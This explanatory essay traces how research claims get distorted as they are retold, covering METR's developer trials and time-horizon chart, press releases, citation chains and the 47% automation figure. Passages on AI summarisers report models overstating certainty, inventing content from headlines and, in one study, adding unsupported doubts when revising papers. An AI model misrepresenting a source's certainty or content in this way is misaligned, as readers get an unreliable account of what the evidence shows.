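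Selective coverage also reduces the likelihood ratio. Suppose a result counts as a clear slowdown if it is at least 1.96 standard deviations on the slow side of zero. A single study has a 2.5% chance of finding one if the tool makes no difference and a 16.9% chance if the tool really slows people by one standard deviation, so the likelihood ratio is 6.7 for a study that readers chose in advance. But if 20 teams ran the study and newspapers would cover any clear slowdown, the chance that readers would see at least one would be 40% if the tool made no difference and 97.5% if it slowed people by that amount, which lowers the ratio to about 2.5. Readers therefore need to know how many teams ran the study to judge how strong the evidence is.

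### METR's developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's experiment on whether AI tools help experienced programmers with their own work. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they reported their own times.

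The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with 34 economists forecasting 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Two of these were the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The researchers warned against overgeneralising, since AI might substantially speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

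The trial therefore contradicts the time-horizon chart less than it seems to. The chart measures tasks by how long they take capable newcomers, whereas the developers in the trial knew their projects well and would probably have done the same work much faster. A model that matches a newcomer may still not help them.

METR (2025) later described how it chose a title for the trial's main graph, which it thought people might share widely without the paper. Its researchers considered the developers' misjudgment a "much more robust" finding than the slowdown. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its lower end was close to zero, but the whole interval was far from the savings developers believed in. The researchers considered the phrase "Developers Overestimate Speedup" but led with the slowdown because they trusted the measurement and thought that playing down a result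 in tension with METR's earlier work could itself mislead. They fitted as much context as they could into the title and subtitle.

The slowdown result spread quickly. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) lists 13 outlets under recent major coverage, and at least eight of the linked stories are about the trial. Reuters covered the trial the day it came out, and Reuters, Fortune and Ars Technica all put the slowdown in their headlines. Sceptics of AI coding tools cited the result. It also inspired a "man vs machine" programming contest with over 100 entrants, which METR helped run and WIRED covered.

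### The follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

| | 2025 trial | Follow-up: returning developers | Follow-up: new recruits |
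|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 | $50 |

Both new intervals include zero. The Star's report of a speedup of about 20% matches only the larger estimate, which comes from ten people.

Selection also affected the data before anyone reported on them. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The study therefore missed the people and work that AI probably helped most, which would make the measured speedup too small. Partly because of conversations with participants, METR thought developers were probably faster with AI than they had been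 in early 2025, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The follow-up seems to have spread less widely than the original. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls the first study being "all over the place", but says its writer had only just come across the February update. In July 2026, five months after the update, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* still presented the original result to Chinese readers under a headline saying that writing code with AI cuts developers' efficiency by 19%. METR's progress report for December to February highlighted only one piece of media coverage, an article about the time-horizon chart. This report is weak evidence because the follow-up came out only days before the end of February. A proper comparison would count articles and shares for both results over equal periods.

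When people did pass on the follow-up, they often made it simpler or more striking. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, describes posts that presented it as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* reported that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part, although METR had data on more than 800 tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes the estimate for the original developers as "essentially unchanged", apparently because −18%, an estimated speedup, was misread as another slowdown.

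Extremity bias would explain the difference in reach. The 2025 result was 43 percentage points from what the developers had forecast. The follow-up's estimate for returning developers was only six points from that forecast, so it matched what many readers already expected. But editors also had a good reason to ignore the follow-up, because METR itself considered the data unreliable. The follow-up's title announced a change of experimental design, which interests few people. Comparing the two results can't separate the effects of surprise, data quality and presentation.

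Later measurements are also hard to sum up in a headline. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that people using AI at work reported a median speedup of three times, but estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the trial. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI tools raised coding productivity, but that the gains did not fully carry through to software output. Checking the code became a bottleneck when firms used AI agents.

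METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which people tried to make a program run faster with help from one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't show how either model compares with working without AI. Even so, studies like this one are a better guide to AI's current effect on programmers than a trial of 16 people using tools from early 2025.

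### Opposite reports about business

Two reports on AI in business, published about ten weeks apart in 2025, also show that people are drawn to extreme results. In *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, Romero (2025) recalls that everyone shared an MIT report in August that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, and then a Wharton report in October that 75% of enterprises already saw a positive return on generative AI.

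Both figures could be true. The MIT report counted pilot projects and looked for a measurable effect on profit and loss, while the Wharton figure is the share of companies with a positive return. If a company ran 20 pilots and 19 failed, its failure rate would be 95%, but it would still have a positive return if the last pilot earned more than all 20 cost.

Romero argues that any one AI study will tend towards an extreme because nobody would share a middling result, and that authors and readers then exaggerate further. He may be right, but two widely shared reports aren't enough to show it. Testing his claim would also require collecting middling reports and checking how widely people shared them. METR's follow-up is one such report, and it did reach some readers, though often in a more extreme form.

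### Units, single numbers and prior beliefs

Surprise is probably not the only thing that helps a result spread. METR's time-horizon chart and its developer trial pointed in opposite directions and both became famous, so a result can spread whether or not it favours AI. Both results also use familiar units. Everyone knows what an hour is, but a benchmark score means little to someone who hasn't seen the benchmark. METR found that many people took its chart as a claim about all tasks. This shows that they readily gave the hours their own meaning, but not that they shared the chart because of its units. To test that, researchers could show people the same result in hours and in benchmark points, then compare how often they shared each version.

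There is a little more evidence about single numbers, since people evidently cut a result down to one number when they retell it. The follow-up gave two estimates, each with a wide interval, and both The Star and the posts Bowley describes kept only the larger estimate. It is still a guess that results starting with one number spread further, and the time-horizon chart doesn't fit that guess well, because people quote its doubling time as seven, four or three months.

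The evidence that people share what fits their beliefs comes mostly from observers. The Star describes investors and industry watchers who search METR's chart for signs that AI is speeding up or slowing down, or "merely that it confirms what they already believed". Sceptics used the trial in a similar way. But the trial contradicted the forecasts of nearly everyone METR asked, so it should have spread less if people shared only what they agreed with. Perhaps a result spreads most when it surprises one audience and confirms what another believed, because the first argues about it while the second repeats it. That would fit both the chart and the trial, but it is conjecture based on two cases.

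## What is lost when a finding is retold

People who described METR's follow-up trial often kept one of its two estimates and dropped the interval around it. They didn't need a motive, since there is usually less space for a retelling than for the original. The next person may then work from the retelling alone. Psychologists and computer scientists have set up chains of such retellings to see what gets lost.

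### Conversation and repeated summaries

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, gave people media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. In each of 15 chains, the first person discussed it with a second, who talked to a third, and so on through up to ten people. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the last, all three distorted. People along the chain also added seven pieces of their own, and two of these survived to the end.

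Most of the information was lost early. After the first two positions, each remaining piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each step. Even that rate matters because a finding often needs several qualifications at once. METR's time horizon needs at least four: the hours are human working time, the chance of success is 50%, the tasks are software tasks, and the estimate has a wide interval. If each had an independent 80% chance of surviving a retelling, all four would survive one retelling 41% of the time (0.8⁴) and three retellings only 7% of the time (0.8¹²).

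The alarm travelled better than the information. Positive statements about triclosan disappeared faster than negative ones, so the conversations became more negative as they went on. Listeners also moved almost halfway from their earlier view towards the tone of what they heard:

new view = old view + 0.45 × (tone of the message − old view)

A person's view of the risk is scored from 0 (no risk) to 1 (high risk), and a message's tone is the share of negative sentences among those that took a side. Someone who started at 0.4 and heard a message with a tone of 0.8 would move to 0.58. People also tended to pass on more of the information that fitted their own view, though the correlation was weak. When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated longer chains of retelling, a balanced message introduced to a worried group came to reflect the group's worry. A person could learn from a friend that METR's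 chart is frightening without learning what it measures. But the experiment was about a chemical hazard, and excitement about a technology may not spread in the same way.

A retelling can go wrong because it is short or because it is based on another retelling. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated the two causes. They took 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters long, and paid online workers to shorten them in five steps to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 64 characters. Each worker in a chain saw only the previous worker's summary. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths directly from the abstracts, so any difference between the two groups came from the repeated retelling.

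The chains did worst on the most important part, the study's conclusion, which they represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other factors. The last summary in one chain contradicted the study.

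When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at summaries based on the best one from the previous step in a chain, most kinds of fact, though not the conclusion, survived at least as well as in summaries of the original abstract, perhaps because the text was easier to follow. Workers who knew more about the topic lost fewer facts when they summarized the abstract itself, but their knowledge made no significant difference to the facts that survived in a chain. Similarly, an expert who reads only a news story about METR's chart can't work out which interval the journalist left out.

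### Press offices and journalists

Much of the exaggeration that scientists often blame on journalists starts in press releases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, such as by turning "drinking wine is associated with cancer" into "drinking wine causes cancer".

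| Type of exaggeration | Press releases | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Claims about people from animal or cell studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggerated releases didn't clearly get more coverage. Newspapers and broadcasters' websites picked up 57% of the releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table alone can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same topics.

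Several of the same researchers then ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). They worked with nine press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases to different edits. One edit matched the strength of the causal claims to the evidence. Another added a statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect. Press officers could reject the changes. The researchers then examined 2,257 news items.

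The randomised comparison showed only a small effect. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news items when the researchers had tried to correct the release's claims and in 52% when they hadn't. But there was little chance of seeing a large effect, because only 35 of the 144 releases assigned to have their claims corrected were changed. Of the rest, 55 already matched the evidence, 30 made no causal claim, and press officers rejected the suggestions for 24. When Adams and colleagues instead compared releases by what they finally contained, the gap in headlines was much larger, at 60% against 32%. That comparison wasn't randomised, so the press offices that chose careful wording may have differed in other ways.

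News stories picked up the inserted caveats less often than the corrected claims. Only 20% of news items included a statement about cause and effect when the release had one, and none did when the release left it out. Researchers are therefore more likely to get a limitation to the public by building it into the main claim than by adding it as a separate sentence. Neither edit measurably reduced coverage, so press offices seem to lose little by being careful. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that causal exaggeration in releases declined after the 2014 study.

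### AI summarisers

Many readers now get research through AI summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, checked whether 4,900 summaries from ten models made broader claims than the original texts. They looked for three changes: from a finding about particular people to one about a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a description to a recommendation. In one trial, a drug at two specified weekly doses improved blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes over 26 weeks. A summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

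Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion of this kind. Among AI summaries of the same abstracts, the count was 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies raised its count to 80. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. But experts wrote the human summaries for doctors, and university press offices might have done no better than the models. Some of the changes were also harmless, since a shift from "was" to "is" counted even if the evidence justified it.

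Those models are now old, and tests on newer ones give a more mixed picture. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite scientific findings as if for The New York Times, then had another model judge whether each result sounded more or less certain than the original. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 50% of findings more certain and 20% less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% more certain and 24% less certain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reduced certainty more often than it increased it, making 15% of findings more certain and 31% less certain. The judging model agreed with the average human view better than a typical individual did, but people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds.

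When a small Claude model repeatedly paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% of them became more certain after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round.

The evidence on how to prevent these errors is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions when they set the models' randomness to zero, but Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next word increased distortion. In the first study, asking for accuracy made the errors more common. In the second, instructions that included one to preserve certainty reduced the share of findings distorted in news rewriting from 64% to 42%. These instructions also made errors in the two directions about equally common, which removes the overall bias but doesn't help someone who reads a single summary.

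AI models can also add caution that the original lacked. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so they would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the researchers' claims and retracted 8%, and it often added doubts that nothing in the paragraph supported. Two doctoral students who checked its changes against the full papers judged that most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but that most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. When Liao and colleagues asked only for polishing, the added doubts disappeared.

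*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) found that repeatedly passing texts through an AI model can erase most of the differences in how certain they sound. The researchers wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners with the same facts but different tones, from very tentative to absolutely sure, and passed each through 100 successive calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. The texts' scores on a ten-point assertiveness scale spanned 4.8 points at the start and 0.6 at the end, when all were close to 4.4. The tentative texts had become firmer and the overconfident ones milder.

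A moderate tone deprives readers of information, even though it may look like an improvement. If strong and weak studies both come out sounding moderately confident, readers can learn almost nothing about the strength of the evidence from a summary's tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara also tracked 26 details in a made-up news story about library renovations, of which about nine survived on average. The name of the city always survived, while hedged wording, quotations and percentages usually disappeared within a few steps. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts. Real news rarely passes through 100 models, though most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

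Some qualifications may disappear before anyone retells a paper. *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of machine-learning papers for testing summarisers, compares abstracts from before and after AI writing tools spread. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "show" stayed level. AI editing could explain this, but so could a change in the kinds of paper people write.

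### METR's finding in other people's words

These losses also occur outside the laboratory when people retell METR's time horizon finding. They often leave out that the horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans, that it is set at a 50% chance of success, that it covers only software tasks, or that the estimate has a confidence interval.

People retelling the result soon left out that it was limited to software. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, complained that social media posts had applied the result to tasks in general, though the paper had not. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* corrected readers who thought the paper predicted that AI would be able to do a month of almost any remote work within five years.

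The best-known misreading confuses how long a task takes people with how long an AI can work alone. METR's own wording made this easy. In its 2025 announcement, METR projected that AI agents would "independently complete" many software tasks that "currently take humans days or weeks", which puts the AI's independence next to a duration that describes human work. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, reprints this passage and then describes the trend in his own words as a doubling in "the duration of tasks that models can reliably perform". His description doesn't mention humans, so a reader could easily suppose that the duration is how long the model works.

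An AI with a five-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, or it might work all night and fail. The horizon also doesn't measure how much supervision the AI would need. In its January 2026 note, METR considers whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project, either alone or with a manager's usual feedback. It concludes that there is no right answer, because its task suite had no interactive tasks.

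In February 2026, two pieces brought the chart to a much larger audience. *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026), an MIT Technology Review article, reported Opus 4.5's result of about five hours along with its range of two to 20 hours. Sydney Von Arx of METR told Huckins that people were reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways", a remark Thompson later quoted in his own list of misunderstandings.

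In *Something Big Is Happening* (Shumer, 2026), the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer warned that most people had not noticed how good AI had become. X counted 73 million views of the essay within two days, though Benjamin Hart calls that count unreliable in *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), a column reposted by QOSHE. Gary Marcus replied in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that the essay "stumbles on the facts", especially about reliability. An online summary of the essay reports that METR tracks the "task duration AI can complete independently". This wording, which is the summariser's rather than Shumer's, keeps METR's "independently" but omits that the duration is how long the task takes a human expert.

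Wes Roth's retelling in the newsletter Natural20 is excited but gets the axis right. He explains that the vertical axis shows how long the work took humans, "not how long the AI took", and lists coding, cybersecurity and machine learning as the kinds of task. But he writes that Opus 4.5 could "reliably" complete tasks of over five hours. For Opus 4.6, he gives the estimate of 14.5 hours and says the interval "stretches up to 98 hours", but omits its lower end. METR's March correction later lowered both figures.

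AI summaries also retold Huckins's article. One, labelled as an AI summary on the page, keeps the human time and the full range but describes METR as an MIT research group. A much less accurate one, AInauten News' *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, describes METR's most famous output as a "bar chart" of how many "autonomous replication and hacking tasks" a model can solve. The chart has no bars and doesn't count solved tasks. A third, *MIT Review Explains AI's Most Misunderstood Graph* (2026), presents the article as a piece about the benchmark charts that accompany new models, and warns against reading too much into gains of a few percentage points.

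The last two contain errors too different for overgeneralisation to explain. They look like guesses from the headline, perhaps because the software never had access to the full article. If so, the experiments above understate the risk, since the researchers always gave the models the text to summarise. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that AI literature tools should report how much they left out and how easily a reader could recover it. AInauten News links to Huckins's article, so a reader can recover everything with one click, but someone who believes the summary has little reason to check.

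The table shows which details each retelling included when it stated the finding. Some retellings may give the missing details elsewhere. One of them is a podcast summary, *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, which gives AI models a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert an hour.

| Retelling | Human time | 50% success | Software tasks | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
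| Podcast summary (*Beth Barnes*) | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| 3Blue1Brown | Lost | "Reliably" | Lost | Lost |
| Natural20 | Kept | "Reliably" | Kept | Upper end only |
| Online summary of Shumer | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| AI summary of Huckins | Kept | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| AInauten News | Lost | Lost | Changed to hacking | Lost |

None of the six examples kept all four details. Six are too few to show how common each error is, but only one included the 50% success rate, fewer than included the human time. Without that rate, readers may also remember the wrong number. If "reliably" means succeeding at least four times out of five, a model with a five-hour 50% horizon can reliably do only tasks that take a person about an hour, given the usual gap between 50% and 80% horizons.

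## How citation can make a weak claim look established

Researchers also retell findings when they cite one another. A citation looks like evidence, but the cited paper may contain no data and only cite a third paper. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced one medical claim through all the papers that discussed it, and his terms for what he found are also useful for claims about AI.

### One claim in 242 papers

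Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists thought that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and found 242 papers that addressed the claim by October 2007, containing 675 citations about it. He marked each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and noted which papers reported experiments on the question. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with experimental data.

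Four of the most influential papers reported experiments that supported the claim. All four came from the same laboratory, two of them probably described mostly the same data, and none gave a proper count of how many fibres were affected. Six other papers had results that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, though a typical sample contains thousands. Two more came from the laboratory behind the supportive papers and reported some of the same molecules in patients with other muscle diseases.

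The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments, and the six critical papers received the other 6%. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*. Nobody had published a rebuttal of the critical results. The laboratory never cited one of its own critical papers again, although it cited other experimental papers about β amyloid 104 times.

Greenberg tested how much the bias mattered by altering the network so that papers making the claim also cited the equivalent critical work available at the time. He then ranked the papers with a method like the one search engines use to find authoritative web pages. Five of the six neglected papers now counted as authorities alongside the supportive ones.

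### How the paths multiply

Greenberg also counted citation paths, chains of one or more citations leading from one paper to another, and found 220,553 supportive ones. A network of six papers shows how paths can so greatly outnumber papers.

Suppose paper A reports an experiment that supports a claim, and paper B reports one that contradicts it. Papers C, D, E and F contain no new data. Each cites A and all the earlier papers in this group, but none cites B.

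| Paper | New data? | Cites | Paths it adds | Total paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, for the claim | None | 0 | 0 |
| B | Yes, against the claim | None | 0 | 0 |
| C | No | A | 1 | 1 |
| D | No | A, C | 3 | 4 |
| E | No | A, C, D | 7 | 11 |
| F | No | A, C, D, E | 15 | 26 |

D adds three citation paths: one to A, one to C, and one to A through C. Once F appears, there are 26 supportive paths and none to B, but the evidence is still one experiment on each side. If the last four papers had each cited both experiments and nothing else, there would be four paths to each experiment.

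The number of citation paths roughly doubles with each new paper that cites all the earlier ones. Eighteen such papers would produce 262,125 paths, more than Greenberg found. His large count is therefore weak evidence that anything went wrong, since a sound claim would also collect many paths in a field where researchers often cite each other.

About 63% of the citation paths passed through a single review article, and 95% passed through four reviews by one research group, compared with 2% and 8% for papers chosen at random. None of the four reviews reported new data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold, while the critical side reached only 21 citations and 28 paths. Greenberg calls this growth in apparent support *amplification*.

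### When citation changes the claim

Greenberg's third distortion is *invention*, in which authors use citations to make a claim look like a fact when no study has established it. Greenberg found 27 papers stating that β amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear in the muscle, which would make it a better candidate for the cause. These papers supported the idea with 37 citations. Nine of the citations were to papers with no statement about timing, and others were to papers that offered the idea only as a hypothesis. One group had written that the deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited them when stating as fact that the deposits come first.

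Some papers cited a real result but reversed its implications. One study found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and found it in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three papers cited this study as confirmation, and within ten years those three citations led to 7,848 supportive citation paths. Seven papers also cited conference abstracts as if they were full articles.

Greenberg also found these habits in funding applications. He obtained nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and eight contained biased or invented citations. One proposal used the supposed early build-up of the protein to justify its research plan.

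### A five-sentence letter about addiction

A source can also become famous for something it didn't show. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick wrote to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about the records of 39,946 hospital patients. Of these, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic drug, and Porter and Jick found only four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. That is about one in 3,000. But their patients took the drugs in hospital, so the result is weak evidence of the risk for people who take opioids at home for months for chronic pain.

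*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) reports 608 citations of the letter up to March 2017. Eleven other letters from the same journal and period had a median of 11 citations. Of the 608 citations, 439 (72.2%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. Citations rose markedly after the opioid OxyContin went on sale in 1995. One citing text, quoted by CBS News, described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

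Journalists made similar mistakes when they covered Leung and colleagues' work. BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The ‘80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* reported that about 80% of the citations had used the letter to justify the drugs, which mixes up the two percentages. Leung and colleagues wrote that they "believe" the citations contributed to the opioid crisis. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* presented this as a finding that misuse of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing. Counting citations can't establish that, especially as OxyContin's manufacturer later pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction.

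Peer reviewers rarely check citations systematically, even though peer review is supposed to catch bad ones. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers in AI and human-computer interaction, who treated checking citations as a low priority and looked up only some of them. The researchers also read the reviewer guidelines of six major conferences in these fields and found that only one explicitly encouraged reviewers to look up cited work.

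### From "47% of jobs at risk" to 47% of jobs lost

The best-known number about AI and employment, 47%, has a similar history. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) asked which American jobs computers might be able to do. Together with machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations and judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could perform all the tasks in each one, assuming enough data were available. They trained a statistical model on these judgments and nine characteristics of each job, such as the manual dexterity, originality and persuasion it required. They then used the model to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 0.7 accounted for 47% of American employment.

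The 47% is the share of workers whose occupations passed a cutoff for the technical feasibility of automation. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that would also depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance.

Later writers described Frey and Osborne's result in stronger terms. *Robot-proof* (2019), from their own institution, the Oxford Martin School, called it a "startling prediction" that nearly half of American jobs were at risk. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* turned it into a prediction that 47% of jobs "could be lost". *Oops* (2022), an attack on the study by the think tank ITIF, said that according to the study the same jobs "would likely be eliminated" within 20 years, then treated the prediction as a failure after only nine of those years. So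 people who feared automation and people who dismissed the fear both argued about a forecast of job losses that Frey and Osborne had said they weren't making.

But the two researchers had encouraged this reading. In the same paper, they wrote that readers could see the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-probability occupations likely to go to computers "relatively soon", and suggested "perhaps a decade or two". In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) later insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and that it did not address pace. The claim about pace is hard to reconcile with "a rough timeline". Frey also defended the work to the New Statesman as "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". Careless retelling explains only part of the drift, because some sentences in the original paper support reading it as a forecast.

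Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, questioned the estimate itself. They thought some of the 70 judgments were wrong. For example, the experts had classed accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the official task list for those jobs includes interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. The headline figure also depends heavily on the cutoff of 0.7. It would have been 64% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 31% with a cutoff of 0.9.

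Osborne and Frey defend their model by arguing that it mostly predicted the experts' judgments about occupations that weren't in its training data. This is evidence that the experts were consistent, but they could have been consistently wrong.

Coelli and Borland also compared the probabilities with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. Jobs grew more slowly in occupations with higher scores, but the scores had no clear predictive value once the economists allowed for an older classification of jobs as routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive. Employment in the "high risk" occupations still grew by about 7%. These results suggest that the scores were a poor guide to which jobs would shrink first. As Coelli and Borland acknowledge, the results don't refute an estimate of what is technically possible. The five years also ended before large language models came into wide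 use.

By August 2019, the study had more than 4,100 citations. Other researchers had applied its scores to jobs in Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and elsewhere, and the World Bank had used them for 40 developing countries. These studies added data about which jobs people do in each country, but reused the original scores for which jobs machines can do. Even the best-known rival estimates, which put the share of automatable jobs at 9% and 14%, took their information about automatability from the same 70 judgments, as Osborne and Frey point out. A reader who collected all these percentages might think that a dozen teams had separately examined which jobs machines can do.

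The same may be happening to a newer figure. Cohere's *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026), a blog post from an AI company, describes how the International Monetary Fund and the European Parliament have cited a 2023 estimate that 80% of American workers have tasks exposed to large language models. Cohere argues that people now apply the estimate to questions the original research didn't answer. "Exposed" is at least as easy to misread as "at risk", since a worker can count as exposed without being replaceable.

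### Three watt-hours per query

Many people have read that a request to ChatGPT uses about 3 watt-hours of energy, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, traced this claim to two statements made 14 years apart. In 2009, Google put the energy used by an average search at 0.0003 kilowatt-hours, or 0.3 watt-hours. In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model "likely cost 10 times more" than a keyword search. An academic paper combined the two later that year:

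0.3 watt-hours × 10 = 3 watt-hours

Nobody had measured ChatGPT's energy use. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and he was talking about cost, not energy. Google's search technology had also changed greatly since 2009. When an article gives both the 3 watt-hours and the comparison with Google, they seem to support each other, but the 3 watt-hours was partly calculated from that comparison.

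Luccioni and colleagues then examined 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Fifty-three gave the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with Google. Another 22 gave other precise figures, often in terms of light bulbs or households, which the researchers think probably came from the same estimate. By their count, none of these 75 articles mentioned any uncertainty or named a source. Only five of the 100 called for caution or more transparency. One researcher did the analysis, using a single search, so the exact percentages may not hold for news coverage in general.

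Claims that favour AI can spread in the same way. Luccioni and colleagues found that the often-repeated claim that AI could cut global emissions by 10% goes back to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group, which put the potential at 5 to 10% by 2030. The firm used the range again in a 2023 report that Google commissioned. Neither report shows how the firm calculated the range, yet researchers and journalists have cited it as evidence.

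### How to trace a claim

Greenberg's method needs specialised software for a large network, but anyone can trace a single claim with a simpler version.

1. **Fix the wording.** Write down exactly what the claim is about, how large the number is and what period it covers. "47% of jobs are automatable" and "47% of jobs will disappear" need separate searches.
2. **Collect the texts that repeat it.** Search for the subject as well as the claim. References lead only to work that somebody chose to cite, and Greenberg found the six neglected papers because he had looked for everything on the molecules.
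3. **Mark which texts add data.** The data must bear on the claim itself. A count of truck drivers in Germany is no evidence about whether a machine can drive a truck.
4. **Find the root.** Follow the references back until they reach a measurement, a judgment or a dead end, then count the roots instead of the texts.
5. **Compare the wordings in order of date.** Look for the point at which "may" became "does", "could" became "will", or a condition such as "in hospital" disappeared.

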